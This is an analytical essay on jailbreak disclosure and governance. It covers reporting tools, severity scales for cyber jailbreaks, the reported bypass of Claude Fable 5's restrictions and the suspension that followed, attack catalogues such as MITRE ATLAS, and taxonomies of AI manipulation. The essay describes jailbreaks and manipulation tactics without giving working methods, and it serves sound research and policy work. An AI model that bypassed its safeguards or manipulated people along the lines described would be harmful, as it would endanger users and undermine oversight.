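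In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register recommended refusing the exemption, though her reasoning was more favourable to the researchers than the result. She accepted "AI trustworthiness research" as a coherent category and thought the research would probably count as fair use if the supporters could establish their basic case, which she found unclear. But they also had to show that section 1201 was obstructing the research. She thought the obstacle was instead the companies' control of their own platforms, since a company can suspend an account whether or not copyright law permits the research. She quoted the 2024 safe-harbour paper, which had said that legal protection alone would not prevent suspensions.

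The Register also doubted that the researchers were circumventing anything in the legal sense. Someone who opens a new account after a ban still enters with a valid password, and most of the district courts that had considered this did not count it as circumvention. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the same conclusion covers jailbreak prompts and ways around limits on how fast a user can send requests. Groups that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs had opposed the exemption, arguing that getting past a chatbot's guardrails gives no extra access to a copyrighted work. If so, the research was never forbidden and doesn't need an exemption.

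The refusal gave researchers a useful argument against anyone who threatens them under section 1201, but not immunity. Other techniques may still break that law, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, is a separate risk. In the final rule (Federal Register, 2024), the Librarian called section 1201 "ill-suited" to settling such questions and urged Congress to consider them.

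A new round of the exemption process is under way. Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) reported in April that GitHub was asking programmers which issues it should press in the 2027 cycle. Petitions were due on 24 August. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes on 28 October, with the first comments due on 7 December. The Register also intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for medical-device repair, so the protection for good-faith security research should survive. Exemptions can't oblige a company to reopen a researcher's account, however, so she still depends on developers making the promise proposed in the 2024 paper.

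### One report for several developers

FLARE-AI, the tool the survey was meant to inform, is an attempt to create a single report that works for everyone. Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers or their suppliers, such as Nvidia. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. The people who send reports wanted fewer questions than the people who receive them did.

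The form is meant to satisfy both by first asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database gave any guidance on this. The answers to the first two questions determine which questions come next. Six fields are compulsory, and someone with more to report can fill in up to 30.

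Our researcher would answer no, yes and no. She would then name the affected models, describe the jailbreak, explain how to reproduce it and say when she hopes to publish. She could rate its severity separately for individuals and for society. Academics had asked for that distinction because some flaws that look trivial in a single conversation, such as a chatbot's tendency to flatter people, may do a good deal of damage across millions of users.

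FLARE-AI turns the reporter's answers into a machine-readable file and suggests recipients based on the models she named. She chooses among them, or downloads the file and sends it herself. By default the program keeps no copy, which matters because a central store of unfixed jailbreaks would be a valuable target for attackers.

One possible recipient is CERT/CC, through VINCE, the platform it already uses to coordinate work on software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC's specialists review each report and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and other companies that build on the same model. They can also issue a CVE identifier and a public notice. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the university's Software Engineering Institute and advised the project, points out that someone who finds a flaw in one system usually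 isn't checking whether other vendors' systems have it too.

That process may suit the software around a model better than the model itself. Longpre and colleagues note that there is no clear line between a flawed model and a sound one, since the same prompt may fail once and succeed the next time. Companies change hosted models without giving users a visible version number, so an outsider may be unable to confirm afterwards what was wrong or whether it is fixed. Users also can't tell whether a notice about a flawed version applies to the one they are using.

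When the team released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026, much of its report delivery was still a demonstration. The paper describes sending reports automatically to dozens of developers, agencies and databases, but Zhu and colleagues said at launch that reports went only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the other recipients, the program produced a list of addressees and a file to download. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still called FLARE-AI early-stage and dependent on developers' willingness to engage.

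The consultation showed that researchers could use the form and helped the team remove confusing questions. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether FLARE-AI gets more flaws reported or any flaw repaired sooner. FLARE-AI could also add to a problem that software maintainers already have. Security researchers warned the team that near-identical reports, differing only by a few words in a prompt, could flood the system. Sending each one to a dozen companies would multiply the work of sorting them, unless the companies shared that work.

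### Sharing between developers

Developers could spare the researcher much of this trouble by telling each other about reported flaws. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share such information. If it works well, the researcher needs to reach only one of those three. SpaceXAI may still hear nothing, and the researcher can't know whether the first company passed her report on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell how much information the members share.

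AI companies have mixed motives when deciding whether to warn competitors about a flaw. A warning helps a rival avoid an embarrassing failure and reveals that the sender's own model failed. But each company benefits from the warnings it receives, and a disaster involving any chatbot would probably bring regulation for all of them.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing-house modelled on CERT/CC. It would accept jailbreaks all year round from people whose identity it had checked, and grade them on a single scale with help from outside specialists. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help the finder publish with credit, pay a bounty from a fund that developers contribute to, and release figures on how often each model fails and how long repairs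 take. US federal initiatives have also included calls for an AI cybersecurity clearing-house, and Carnegie Mellon University presents FLARE-AI and CERT/CC as possible parts of it.

A clearing-house would deal with most of our researcher's difficulties. She would sign one agreement, and the person grading her report would not work for the company whose flaw she reported. But developers would fund the clearing-house, so a company that disliked how reports about it were graded could threaten to leave. The clearing-house would also have to hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, including weapons-related ones. FLARE-AI avoids this by storing nothing.

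The hardest case is when a developer still has no fix at the end of the embargo. Project Zero can publish a software flaw on the due date and accept some risk to users. A clearing-house could hardly publish a method for getting chemical-weapons advice, and developers would know this, so the deadline would put little pressure on them. But it could withhold the method and publish the developer's name, the grade and the number of days since the report, much as Project Zero did in its 2025 trial. The confidentiality terms would have to let the clearing-house do this without the developer's consent.

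## How the severity of a jailbreak is graded

A clearing-house that published a jailbreak's severity grade instead of its method would need a scale that developers, governments and researchers all accepted. Software has had one since 2005, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Jailbreaks had no agreed scale when Anthropic drafted its own in the summer of 2026. According to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, the company explicitly modelled its draft on CVSS.

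Someone who gets a chatbot to swear can post the jailbreak the same afternoon, but someone who gets a model to write working attacks on hospital networks has good reason to tell the developer, its competitors and perhaps a government, and to keep the method from everyone else until they have dealt with it. The existence of a jailbreak doesn't show how serious it is, because skilled testers keep finding them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Such findings are too frequent for a government to treat each one as an emergency.

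### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is a restricted version of Mythos, a model with strong cyberattack abilities that the company offers only to selected organisations. According to CNAS, US officials heard within days that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had bypassed the restrictions and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks.

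Anthropic did not immediately fix the bypass and withdraw the model. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using it. Nobody had applied such powers to an AI model before. Anthropic then cut off Fable 5 for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign. *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the controls also blocked Mythos 5.

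Selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to Moon's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

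The two sides had meanwhile argued in public about how bad the bypass was. Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and complained that it had only "verbal evidence". The administration stressed that its source was a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS records both descriptions, neither of which includes a measurement of severity, but no rating from Amazon itself.

After the controls ended, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one vulnerability in question. It named eight models, including Kimi K2.7, an open model, and two from OpenAI. It concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Mythos and had given access only to routine defensive work.

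Anthropic had just lost almost three weeks of business on its best public model, so it had a strong incentive to judge the bypass trivial. Its comparison is good evidence if it is accurate, because taking Fable 5 offline keeps little from attackers who can get the same result from an open model. But Anthropic chose the models, and the comparison covers only one demonstration. The company's own list of cyber activities also classes exploit development as high-risk, so "routine defensive work" is a generous description of showing how to exploit a flaw.

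Outside opinion was divided. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the bypass was minor at most, but admitted to knowing very little about the specifics. Bruce Schneier's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) said only that the restriction "was bypassed within days". Schneier and Anthropic could both be right, because a safeguard can fail without letting anything dangerous through. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a separate dispute soon after the launch, in which a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model with a prompt and Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak.

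For the repair, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests and replies, with the government's help. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to ETV Bharat. The company warned that it would also interfere with some ordinary work, such as coding, for a while. When a developer or government overrates a jailbreak, it causes this kind of disruption to legitimate users for little protection.

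### Four scores and a floor

Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July. Quartz (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners working on it, so the company whose researchers reported the bypass is also helping to decide how future jailbreaks are graded.

The scale goes with a classification of what Fable 5 should refuse. Anthropic divides cyber requests into four groups:

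- *prohibited use*, such as writing ransomware;
- *high-risk dual use*, such as penetration testing, which professionals do every day but attackers do too;
- *low-risk dual use*, such as finding flaws that other tools already find;
- *benign use*, such as fixing a known bug.

The safeguard is meant to block everything in the top two groups. It also blocks many low-risk requests and some benign ones as a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous requests slip through by looking harmless. A jailbreak that only unlocks requests within this margin has bypassed the safeguard but obtained little of what it exists to protect. Anthropic says the June bypass was of this kind.

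A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What the grader asks | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Public tools or models can do the same | Output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks does the technique work on? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
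| Ease of weaponisation | How much work is it to get from the technique to a running attack? | The user must be skilled at steering language models | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

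Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak scores high for gain and low for ease if a specialist must spend a week prompting a model before it produces an attack that few human experts could devise. Unreliable output lowers the gain, because an attacker who has to pick the one working exploit out of twenty still needs expert judgement.

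If the gain is zero, the grader records the finding as CJS-0, or "Informational". Otherwise the four scores add up to a level of CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) includes the example of a CJS-4 finding in which a publicly shared prompt switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks. A database attack of the kind found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

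Graders may raise the calculated level but not lower it, so a developer can't calculate an embarrassing grade and then find reasons to reduce it. A developer that wants a low grade can still be lenient with the four scores used in the calculation. Graders might raise the level if the model revealed a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another one.

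### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with a hypothetical case in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component that many programs use. The flaw caused an emergency in December 2021 because attackers could use it to run their own code on other people's servers.

If that happens in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes that no other tool can find the flaw, the attacker gains a great deal and the jailbreak gets a more severe grade. If it happens today, every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains nothing and the grade is CJS-0. The model does the same thing both times, but what attackers could do without it has changed. Log4Shell's CVSS base score, however, is still 10 out of 10, because it rates the flaw itself and not what any one tool adds.

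A moving baseline is the right way to decide whether to suspend one model, since suspension can remove only what that model adds. But it is a poor measure of overall danger. If an open model will write ransomware for anyone, a jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to write the same ransomware adds almost nothing, yet the ransomware does as much damage as before.

Log4Shell is also an unusually favourable example, because the scanners that raised the baseline can help defenders find and patch vulnerable machines. Baselines also rise when attack tools spread faster than defences, and each new jailbreak then gets a lower grade even though the danger is growing.

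One company's weak safeguards can lower the grades given to jailbreaks of other companies' models in the same way. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found in its tests that safeguards vary widely between leading models, and whatever attackers can get from the weakest model counts as already available when someone jailbreaks a stronger one. If every developer's model leaks the same material, each developer can point to the others and record a zero, which is much the same trap that Shevlane and Dafoe saw in publishing.

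0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme, counts the same fact in the opposite direction. The score in its *Jailbreak Evaluation* depends on four quantities between 0 and 1: the share of vendors affected (*BV*), the share of models affected (*BM*), the share of harmful subjects the technique can be adapted to (*RT*), and the quality of the output (*FD*).

Score = 10 × (0.25 *BV* + 0.15 *BM* + 0.3 *RT* + 0.3 *FD*)

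In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and produces output with an average quality of 80%. It scores 6.95 out of 10. If it worked on all five vendors and all ten models, the score would rise to 8.4. On Anthropic's scale, however, the attacker's gain could fall to zero if four other vendors' models give the same help. That would be perverse if those models gave the help only because of the same jailbreak. The baseline should therefore be what attackers could do without using the technique on any model, rather than what they could do without the model under review.

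### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum will also test the framework on different jailbreaks. Anthropic was still calling its own scale an early draft in late November.

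The Forum's four scores (capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery) closely match Anthropic's. Tom's Hardware calls the documents "strikingly similar" but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's. Some influence is likely, since Anthropic and the three partners that Quartz names all belong to the Forum.

Each score runs from zero to three. A jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic scores zero for gain if the attack is no better than the services criminals already sell, and higher if the attack is stronger than one an attacker could buy. A jailbreak that scores zero still needs a developer's attention, but ordinary policies and security ratings should be enough to handle it.

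At the top of the Forum's scale, a jailbroken model gets a three if it can attack about as well as the same model with no safeguards. Anthropic compares the top of its range with human experts instead. Under the Forum's wording, a weak model that has lost all its safeguards could seem to qualify for both a three, because no safeguards limit it, and a zero, because attackers have better tools. It has to get a zero, or the rating would no longer measure what attackers gain.

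The two scales also score discovery differently. The Forum gives a zero to a jailbreak that takes a great deal of computing, special access or special infrastructure to find. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak can also get a zero because a trusted reporter is keeping the technique confidential. The Forum's test is better when a jailbreak is easy to find but its first finder keeps quiet, because that person's silence is no evidence that nobody else has found it.

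### What publication does to the grade

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gives attackers a substantial advantage on several tasks but takes some skill to use and a lot of computing power to find. The scores below are invented, and the totals leave out any limit the gain score places on the other scores.

| | Reported privately | After the method is public | Once public tools can do the same |
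|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 2 | 2 | – |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 1 | – |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | – |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 0 |

Publishing the method raises the total from 5 to 8, although the model and the technique are unchanged. The researcher's decision to publish therefore changes the grade that is supposed to guide that decision. She can score the jailbreak twice, once as a secret and once as if it were public, and treat the difference as a rough estimate of how much publication would help attackers. She would still have to estimate how much it would help defenders, because neither scale measures how well a fix would work or how many systems would get it.

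A high total also doesn't always justify secrecy. Anthropic's CJS-4 example is a prompt that is already public, so secrecy would not help, and the developer should fix the model and warn people quickly. A secret technique that gives experts a large advantage may have a lower total but need a much stricter embargo. The total doesn't show this difference because it is a sum of the separate scores. Anyone who uses these scales to plan disclosure should look at gain and discovery separately.

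A bounty that paid by the total would also give less to a researcher who kept her jailbreak secret than to someone who reported one already circulating on social media. Paying according to gain and scope would avoid this problem.

The last column of the table could help decide when some embargoes end. For example, a confidentiality agreement for cyber jailbreaks could require regrading every six months and release the researcher once the gain had fallen to zero. By then secrecy would keep little from attackers, though the developer would need to confirm that the method didn't also enable something more dangerous.

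### Who does the grading

By Anthropic's own evidence, the June bypass would probably have scored zero or close to it. The company drafted the scale just after a dispute in which an accepted grade of zero could have saved it a great deal of money. There are good reasons for the moving baseline whoever proposes it, but Anthropic's financial interest is a reason for somebody else to check the comparison with other tools. Anthropic currently reviews the Fable 5 jailbreaks that people submit to it, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint about developers disputing the severity of flaws in their own models applies here too.

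The Frontier Model Forum is only a partial answer. It describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit with six member firms, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Frontier Model Forum). Rivals can challenge a grade that seems too low, and Amazon has already reported another member's failure. But all six would suffer if high grades led to more export controls. Techzine reports that OpenAI, seemingly alarmed by the Fable 5 affair, held back the general release of its GPT-5.6 models.

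CNAS would give the job to two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, and the National Security Agency (NSA). They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants on models from across the industry, grade it, inform the rest of the government and authorise public disclosure. Depending on the grade, the response could be a patch, identity checks for users or, in the most severe cases, cutting off public access. If a jailbreak enabled many more people to attack computers, the government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences.

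CNAS proposes four axes: universality, "depth", the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, and how widely available the jailbreak is. Depth, which the other two scales don't grade separately, measures whether a jailbreak lasts for one exchange, a long conversation, or hours of independent work by an AI agent. This is a useful addition because a complex attack takes many steps. Anthropic reported that the AI Security Institute jailbroke Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours, then needed days to extend the technique to agents.

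Government graders have their own interests. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it may have uses for a jailbreak that the public does not know about, and under this plan it would help decide what the public hears. Officials who had already ordered a suspension might also be reluctant to grade the cause as trivial. An independent laboratory could repeat the comparison with other models and publish the result without the method. That would have helped in June, when the argument was about whether other models could do the same thing.

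### Which tools count

Even an impartial grader needs to know what belongs in the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (June 2025) called this an open question that common industry practices might help to resolve. As Tom's Hardware describes the new framework, its baseline includes tools from both the regular and the black market, but outsiders can't easily find out what the black market sells.

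Five of the eight models that Anthropic named in its comparison were its own. Including them is reasonable because attackers can use them, but it means that a developer can lower the grades of future jailbreaks by releasing more capable models. The baseline can also fall, for example when a company withdraws a hosted model or improves its safeguards, although nobody can recall the copies of open models that people have downloaded. Every grade should therefore include its date and the tools compared, so that later readers can tell whether it still holds.

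How much an attacker gains from a jailbreak also depends on the attacker's skill. Anthropic asks whether the output helps experts "and not only novices", which fits its concern with attacks that nobody could carry out before. But a grader who scores gain by its value to experts could miss that thousands of novices with an expert's ordinary tools might do more damage than a few experts with slightly better ones. Scoring discoverability and ease of weaponisation only partly corrects for this, because those criteria cover how easily people can get and use the jailbreak, not how much hacking skill it replaces.

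According to Kumari, Microsoft instead holds that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. The same prompt may only embarrass the owner of a simple chatbot, but expose customer records if the model can read a company's files. A developer grading a jailbreak in advance cannot know every place where customers have installed its model, so a company that knows where it has installed the model may need to assign its own grade as well.

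### Harms outside the scale

Both industry scales cover only cyberattacks, so they do not grade the jailbreaks for which developers demand the most secrecy, such as those that produce chemical-weapons advice. Cyberattacks are among the easier misuses to grade. A tester can run a scanner and three other models on the same code and see within a day whether the jailbroken model found anything they missed. A chemist would have to judge whether the chemical-weapons advice in our earlier researcher's case goes beyond what libraries already offer, and some of it might be impossible to check without an experiment that nobody should perform.

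Anthropic's cyber classifiers also exclude fraud and scams, including social engineering that involves no malware, though other safeguards may block some of these. Scanners can't measure how well scammers already persuade people without a model's help. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to talk pensioners out of their savings therefore falls outside the CJS scale, regardless of how many people it defrauds.

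## What taxonomies of attacks and of manipulation contain

An auditor who wants to count how often chatbots cheat pensioners must first define cheating. A chatbot might invent a deadline, pose as a friend or conceal who pays for its advice, and the auditor needs a name for each tactic. Researchers have compiled taxonomies that name both tricks played on people and attacks on machines.

A taxonomy of attacks reveals less than an exploit does. An exploit is on the fourth rung of the ladder of detail because anyone who has it can run it. A taxonomy entry usually gives only the general class of an attack (the second rung) or a sketch of the method (the third), so the reader must still choose a target, write the code or text, and test whether it works.

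But a catalogue also does things that a single attack paper can't. It gathers knowledge from dozens of papers, which saves readers, including attackers, from searching for it. It gives people who report flaws and the engineers who receive the reports a shared vocabulary. It can also point to attacks that nobody has tried yet.

Whether a taxonomy suggests new attacks depends partly on its layout. Suppose a locksmith records every known way of opening a lock. A list would contain only those methods, but a grid with tools down the side and the parts of a lock along the top would also show untried combinations as empty squares. A burglar could see from the grid that nobody has yet used a magnet on the bolt, and try it.

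### Two catalogues of attacks on AI systems

MITRE, the non-profit that launched the CVE catalogue of software flaws, also maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a public catalogue of ways to attack AI. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in computer networks. MITRE (2018) described ATT&CK as a "common taxonomy for both offense and defense". The offence it mentioned was red teaming, but intruders can also read the catalogue.

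ATLAS sorts techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting into a system or avoiding detection. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July version, has 16 tactics, 14 of which have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, are specific to AI. A technique's entry has an identifier, a description of a few sentences or paragraphs, the kinds of system it applies to, and a maturity grade.

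MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced those grades in September 2025. *Feasible* means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, *Demonstrated* means a red team or similar exercise has made it work on a realistic system, and *Realized* means attackers have used it in a real incident. The catalogue then had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 33 case studies and 26 mitigations. That is more than four techniques and sub-techniques for each mitigation, though one mitigation can work against several techniques.

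The argument that attackers already know what researchers publish is stronger for techniques marked Realized, which at least one attacker has used, than for those marked Feasible, which may be new to every attacker. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a newer filter that lets readers separate emerging techniques from mature ones. The filter is meant to help defenders decide what to deal with first, but an attacker could use it to find methods that defenders have not yet encountered.

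MITRE builds ATLAS from public submissions and industry contributions. Sixteen organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, contributed to the phase of work that ended with the April 2026 update. According to Cunningham and Dotter, this work helped develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 20 case studies and over 10 mitigations, many of them about AI agents. MITRE now updates the catalogue every month.

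One technique in ATLAS is searching for published papers on the weaknesses of a type of model, and for existing code that carries out the attacks. Its grade is Demonstrated, which means MITRE doesn't claim that anyone has done this in a real incident. This is only weak evidence that attackers ignore the literature, because reading rarely leaves a trace. MITRE does grade the collection of public AI models and data as Realized. It notes that attackers may open accounts to get past registration forms, so asking only for an email address may not keep them out.

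Parts of ATLAS may soon move up the ladder. The same project wrote code for imitating attacks, starting with attacks on companies' chatbots, and testers can choose which model it uses. MITRE plans to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera, its tool for automating such tests. Defenders could then test their own systems instead of reading about what might go wrong. But a working attack is still an artefact when a catalogue links to it, so MITRE will face the same decision about each script as any other publisher of artefacts.

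The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a different kind of catalogue, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) compiled the current edition from a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. They came from NIST, the American and British governments' AI institutes, Northeastern University and Cisco, and wrote for people who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems.

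NIST's taxonomy covers defences as well as attacks and discusses where those defences fail. Vassilev and colleagues list limiting the release of public information and artefacts as a possible defence against direct attacks on a model, but warn that this may also hinder beneficial uses. They presumably mean information about a particular system, since they publish the general classes of attack themselves.

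How much an entry reveals depends on how complicated the attack is. The section on jailbreaks describes eight methods that people carry out by hand, mostly in one or two sentences, sometimes with an example. A reader could try some of them straight away. Attacks that rely on automated searches get a similar amount of space, but to use one, a reader would need to find the original paper, understand it, and write or obtain the program. The taxonomy has more than 400 references, which help with finding the paper. When an attack is mainly a trick of wording, its name nearly describes the method, so there is little difference between the second and third rungs. The same is true of many ways of manipulating people.

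A shared vocabulary is useful only if people apply it in the same way. In the NIST index, data poisoning (corrupting the examples from which a model learns) has the same number wherever it appears. Model poisoning (tampering with the model itself) has three different numbers, depending on the heading, so two people could file the same incident under different numbers. NIST has since flagged an error on the page where the index begins.

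### The defence of cataloguing published attacks

Unlike these two official catalogues, surveys of research often set out to list attacks that nobody has tried. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reviews attacks that use diffusion models, the kind of AI behind many image generators. Alotaibi and Ahmed, the two researchers who withheld their collection of jailbreaks but published the program that produced it, started with 154 papers and kept 50. Eighteen describe attacks on image classifiers and only four describe attacks on text systems. The rest cover other targets, defences, and older attacks for comparison.

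They defend the survey on the grounds that everything in it was already public. They argue that a clearer overview helps the people who defend, test and regulate AI systems more than it helps adversaries determined enough to read all the original papers. They outline how each attack works but leave out harmful prompts, model outputs and attack code. They list open questions about evaluation and defence before those about building stronger attacks.

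Their argument is sound for the adversaries they mention, but a survey saves the most effort for people who would not have read several dozen papers. Many of them couldn't build anything from an outline. Those who could, but had never thought of looking, are in what Shevlane and Dafoe called the Goldilocks zone. Leaving out the code also protects less than it seems to, because the survey's spreadsheet links to each paper's code, which defenders need to repeat the experiments but attackers can also use.

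The argument that the material is already public doesn't apply to attacks that don't exist yet. Alotaibi and Ahmed identify five gaps in research on attacks against language models and suggest experiments to fill them. They name defences that nobody has tested against an attacker who knows how they work, and a method from image research that might defeat them. They acknowledge that their review makes it easier to adapt such methods to text. Because there were only four earlier papers on text to collect, most of the survey's value and risk comes from the gaps it identifies and the experiments it suggests.

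The shared vocabulary is easier to justify because it gives defenders a lasting advantage and helps attackers very little. A defender has to communicate with strangers, such as the researcher who found the flaw, the developer of another affected model and perhaps a regulator. An attacker working alone can call a technique anything she likes, and criminals who trade tools can make up their own common names.

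An empty square helps anyone able to fill it. For the survey, that takes machine learning skill, and most people who have it are probably academics or company researchers who would publish or report their findings. Breaking a defence that is still only a proposal also keeps developers from relying on it. The balance shifts toward attackers when a gap is easy to fill and the untested defence already protects real users. A single attacker could then use the idea secretly for months while defenders wait for someone to do the study.

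The vocabulary of a grid doesn't depend on listing the untried combinations. Its compiler can publish the names and the attacks that people have already carried out, and send any untried combination that would be easy to carry out to whoever maintains the defence before publishing it. Alotaibi and Ahmed similarly suggest that researchers who take up their open questions contact the companies that provide the models before releasing an attack, particularly one that works on closed commercial systems.

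### Defining manipulation

Compilers of manipulation taxonomies face disagreement about whether a given case is an attack at all, a problem that compilers of attack catalogues mostly avoid. For example, an advertiser, a doctor giving a warning and a friend making a plea are all trying to change somebody's mind.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) draws four concepts from the philosophical and technical literature and examines how researchers might measure each.

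| Concept | Meaning | A way to measure it | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing a person would increase the reward that the system gets in training | Draw a diagram of causes and look for a path from the system's action, through the person, to the reward | People may disagree about what belongs in the diagram |
| Intent | The system acts as if it had planned the effect | Alter the effects of its actions and see whether it adapts to keep its influence | Researchers don't agree on what counts as planning |
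| Covertness | The person doesn't know how the system is trying to change them | Ask people, or test how well they understand the system | The question may suggest the answer |
| Harm | The person would have been better off without the system's action | Compare the person with how they would have changed anyway | Nobody can observe that alternative |

Suppose a video service trains its recommender to maximise viewing time. The recommender then has an incentive to influence viewers, and might learn to steer them into long series because people who have already watched for three hours are reluctant to stop. It may not act on that incentive, and a system without one could still manipulate someone by accident. Carroll and colleagues include incentives in their account because changing what a system is rewarded for may prevent manipulation.

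They wrote mainly about systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. They left out the deliberate use of AI to manipulate others because earlier research had studied it extensively. Their entries are also among the least useful to a manipulator, who already knows her own incentives and intentions. The entries are more useful to an auditor, but she may need the company's permission to apply them, and companies rarely give it when the results could embarrass them.

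El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, come closer to describing techniques. Most of them worked at Google, many at its AI laboratory DeepMind. They define a manipulative output by three conditions:

1. The system produces and communicates it in a manner likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
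2. It exploits mental shortcuts and biases, or misrepresents information.
3. It is likely to undermine people's ability to make their own decisions well.

Rational persuasion also meets the first condition, but it relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. The distinction matters to El-Sayed and colleagues because they think earlier work focused on the outcomes of persuasion and neglected the process. Tricking someone into exercising more has a good outcome but still bypasses their judgement.

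The paper therefore maps the mechanisms of persuasion, meaning the psychological processes through which it works, to the features of AI models that make them possible. It presents the map as a starting point, not a complete list. The map is for people who want to reduce harm, and the paper describes several uses for it, including red teaming, training programs to detect manipulation, and instructing models to avoid it. These uses need fairly concrete descriptions, and a description that enables a model to recognise false urgency may also be enough to instruct a model to create it.

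The scope of El-Sayed and colleagues' paper includes text that a person could copy word for word to manipulate somebody else, but not general information about which persuasive strategies exist or how to manipulate people. A chatbot that explained their map to an aspiring fraudster would therefore fall outside the scope. This boundary happens to lie between the third and fourth rungs of the ladder. Excluding general information is a reasonable way to keep a project manageable, but it doesn't show that such information is harmless.

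A few months later Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, arranged the terms in a hierarchy. They treat persuasion as a form of influence that people can in principle resist, manipulation as covert persuasion that exploits weaknesses in how people decide, and deception as manipulation that works by creating false beliefs. They borrowed much of this from the two earlier papers.

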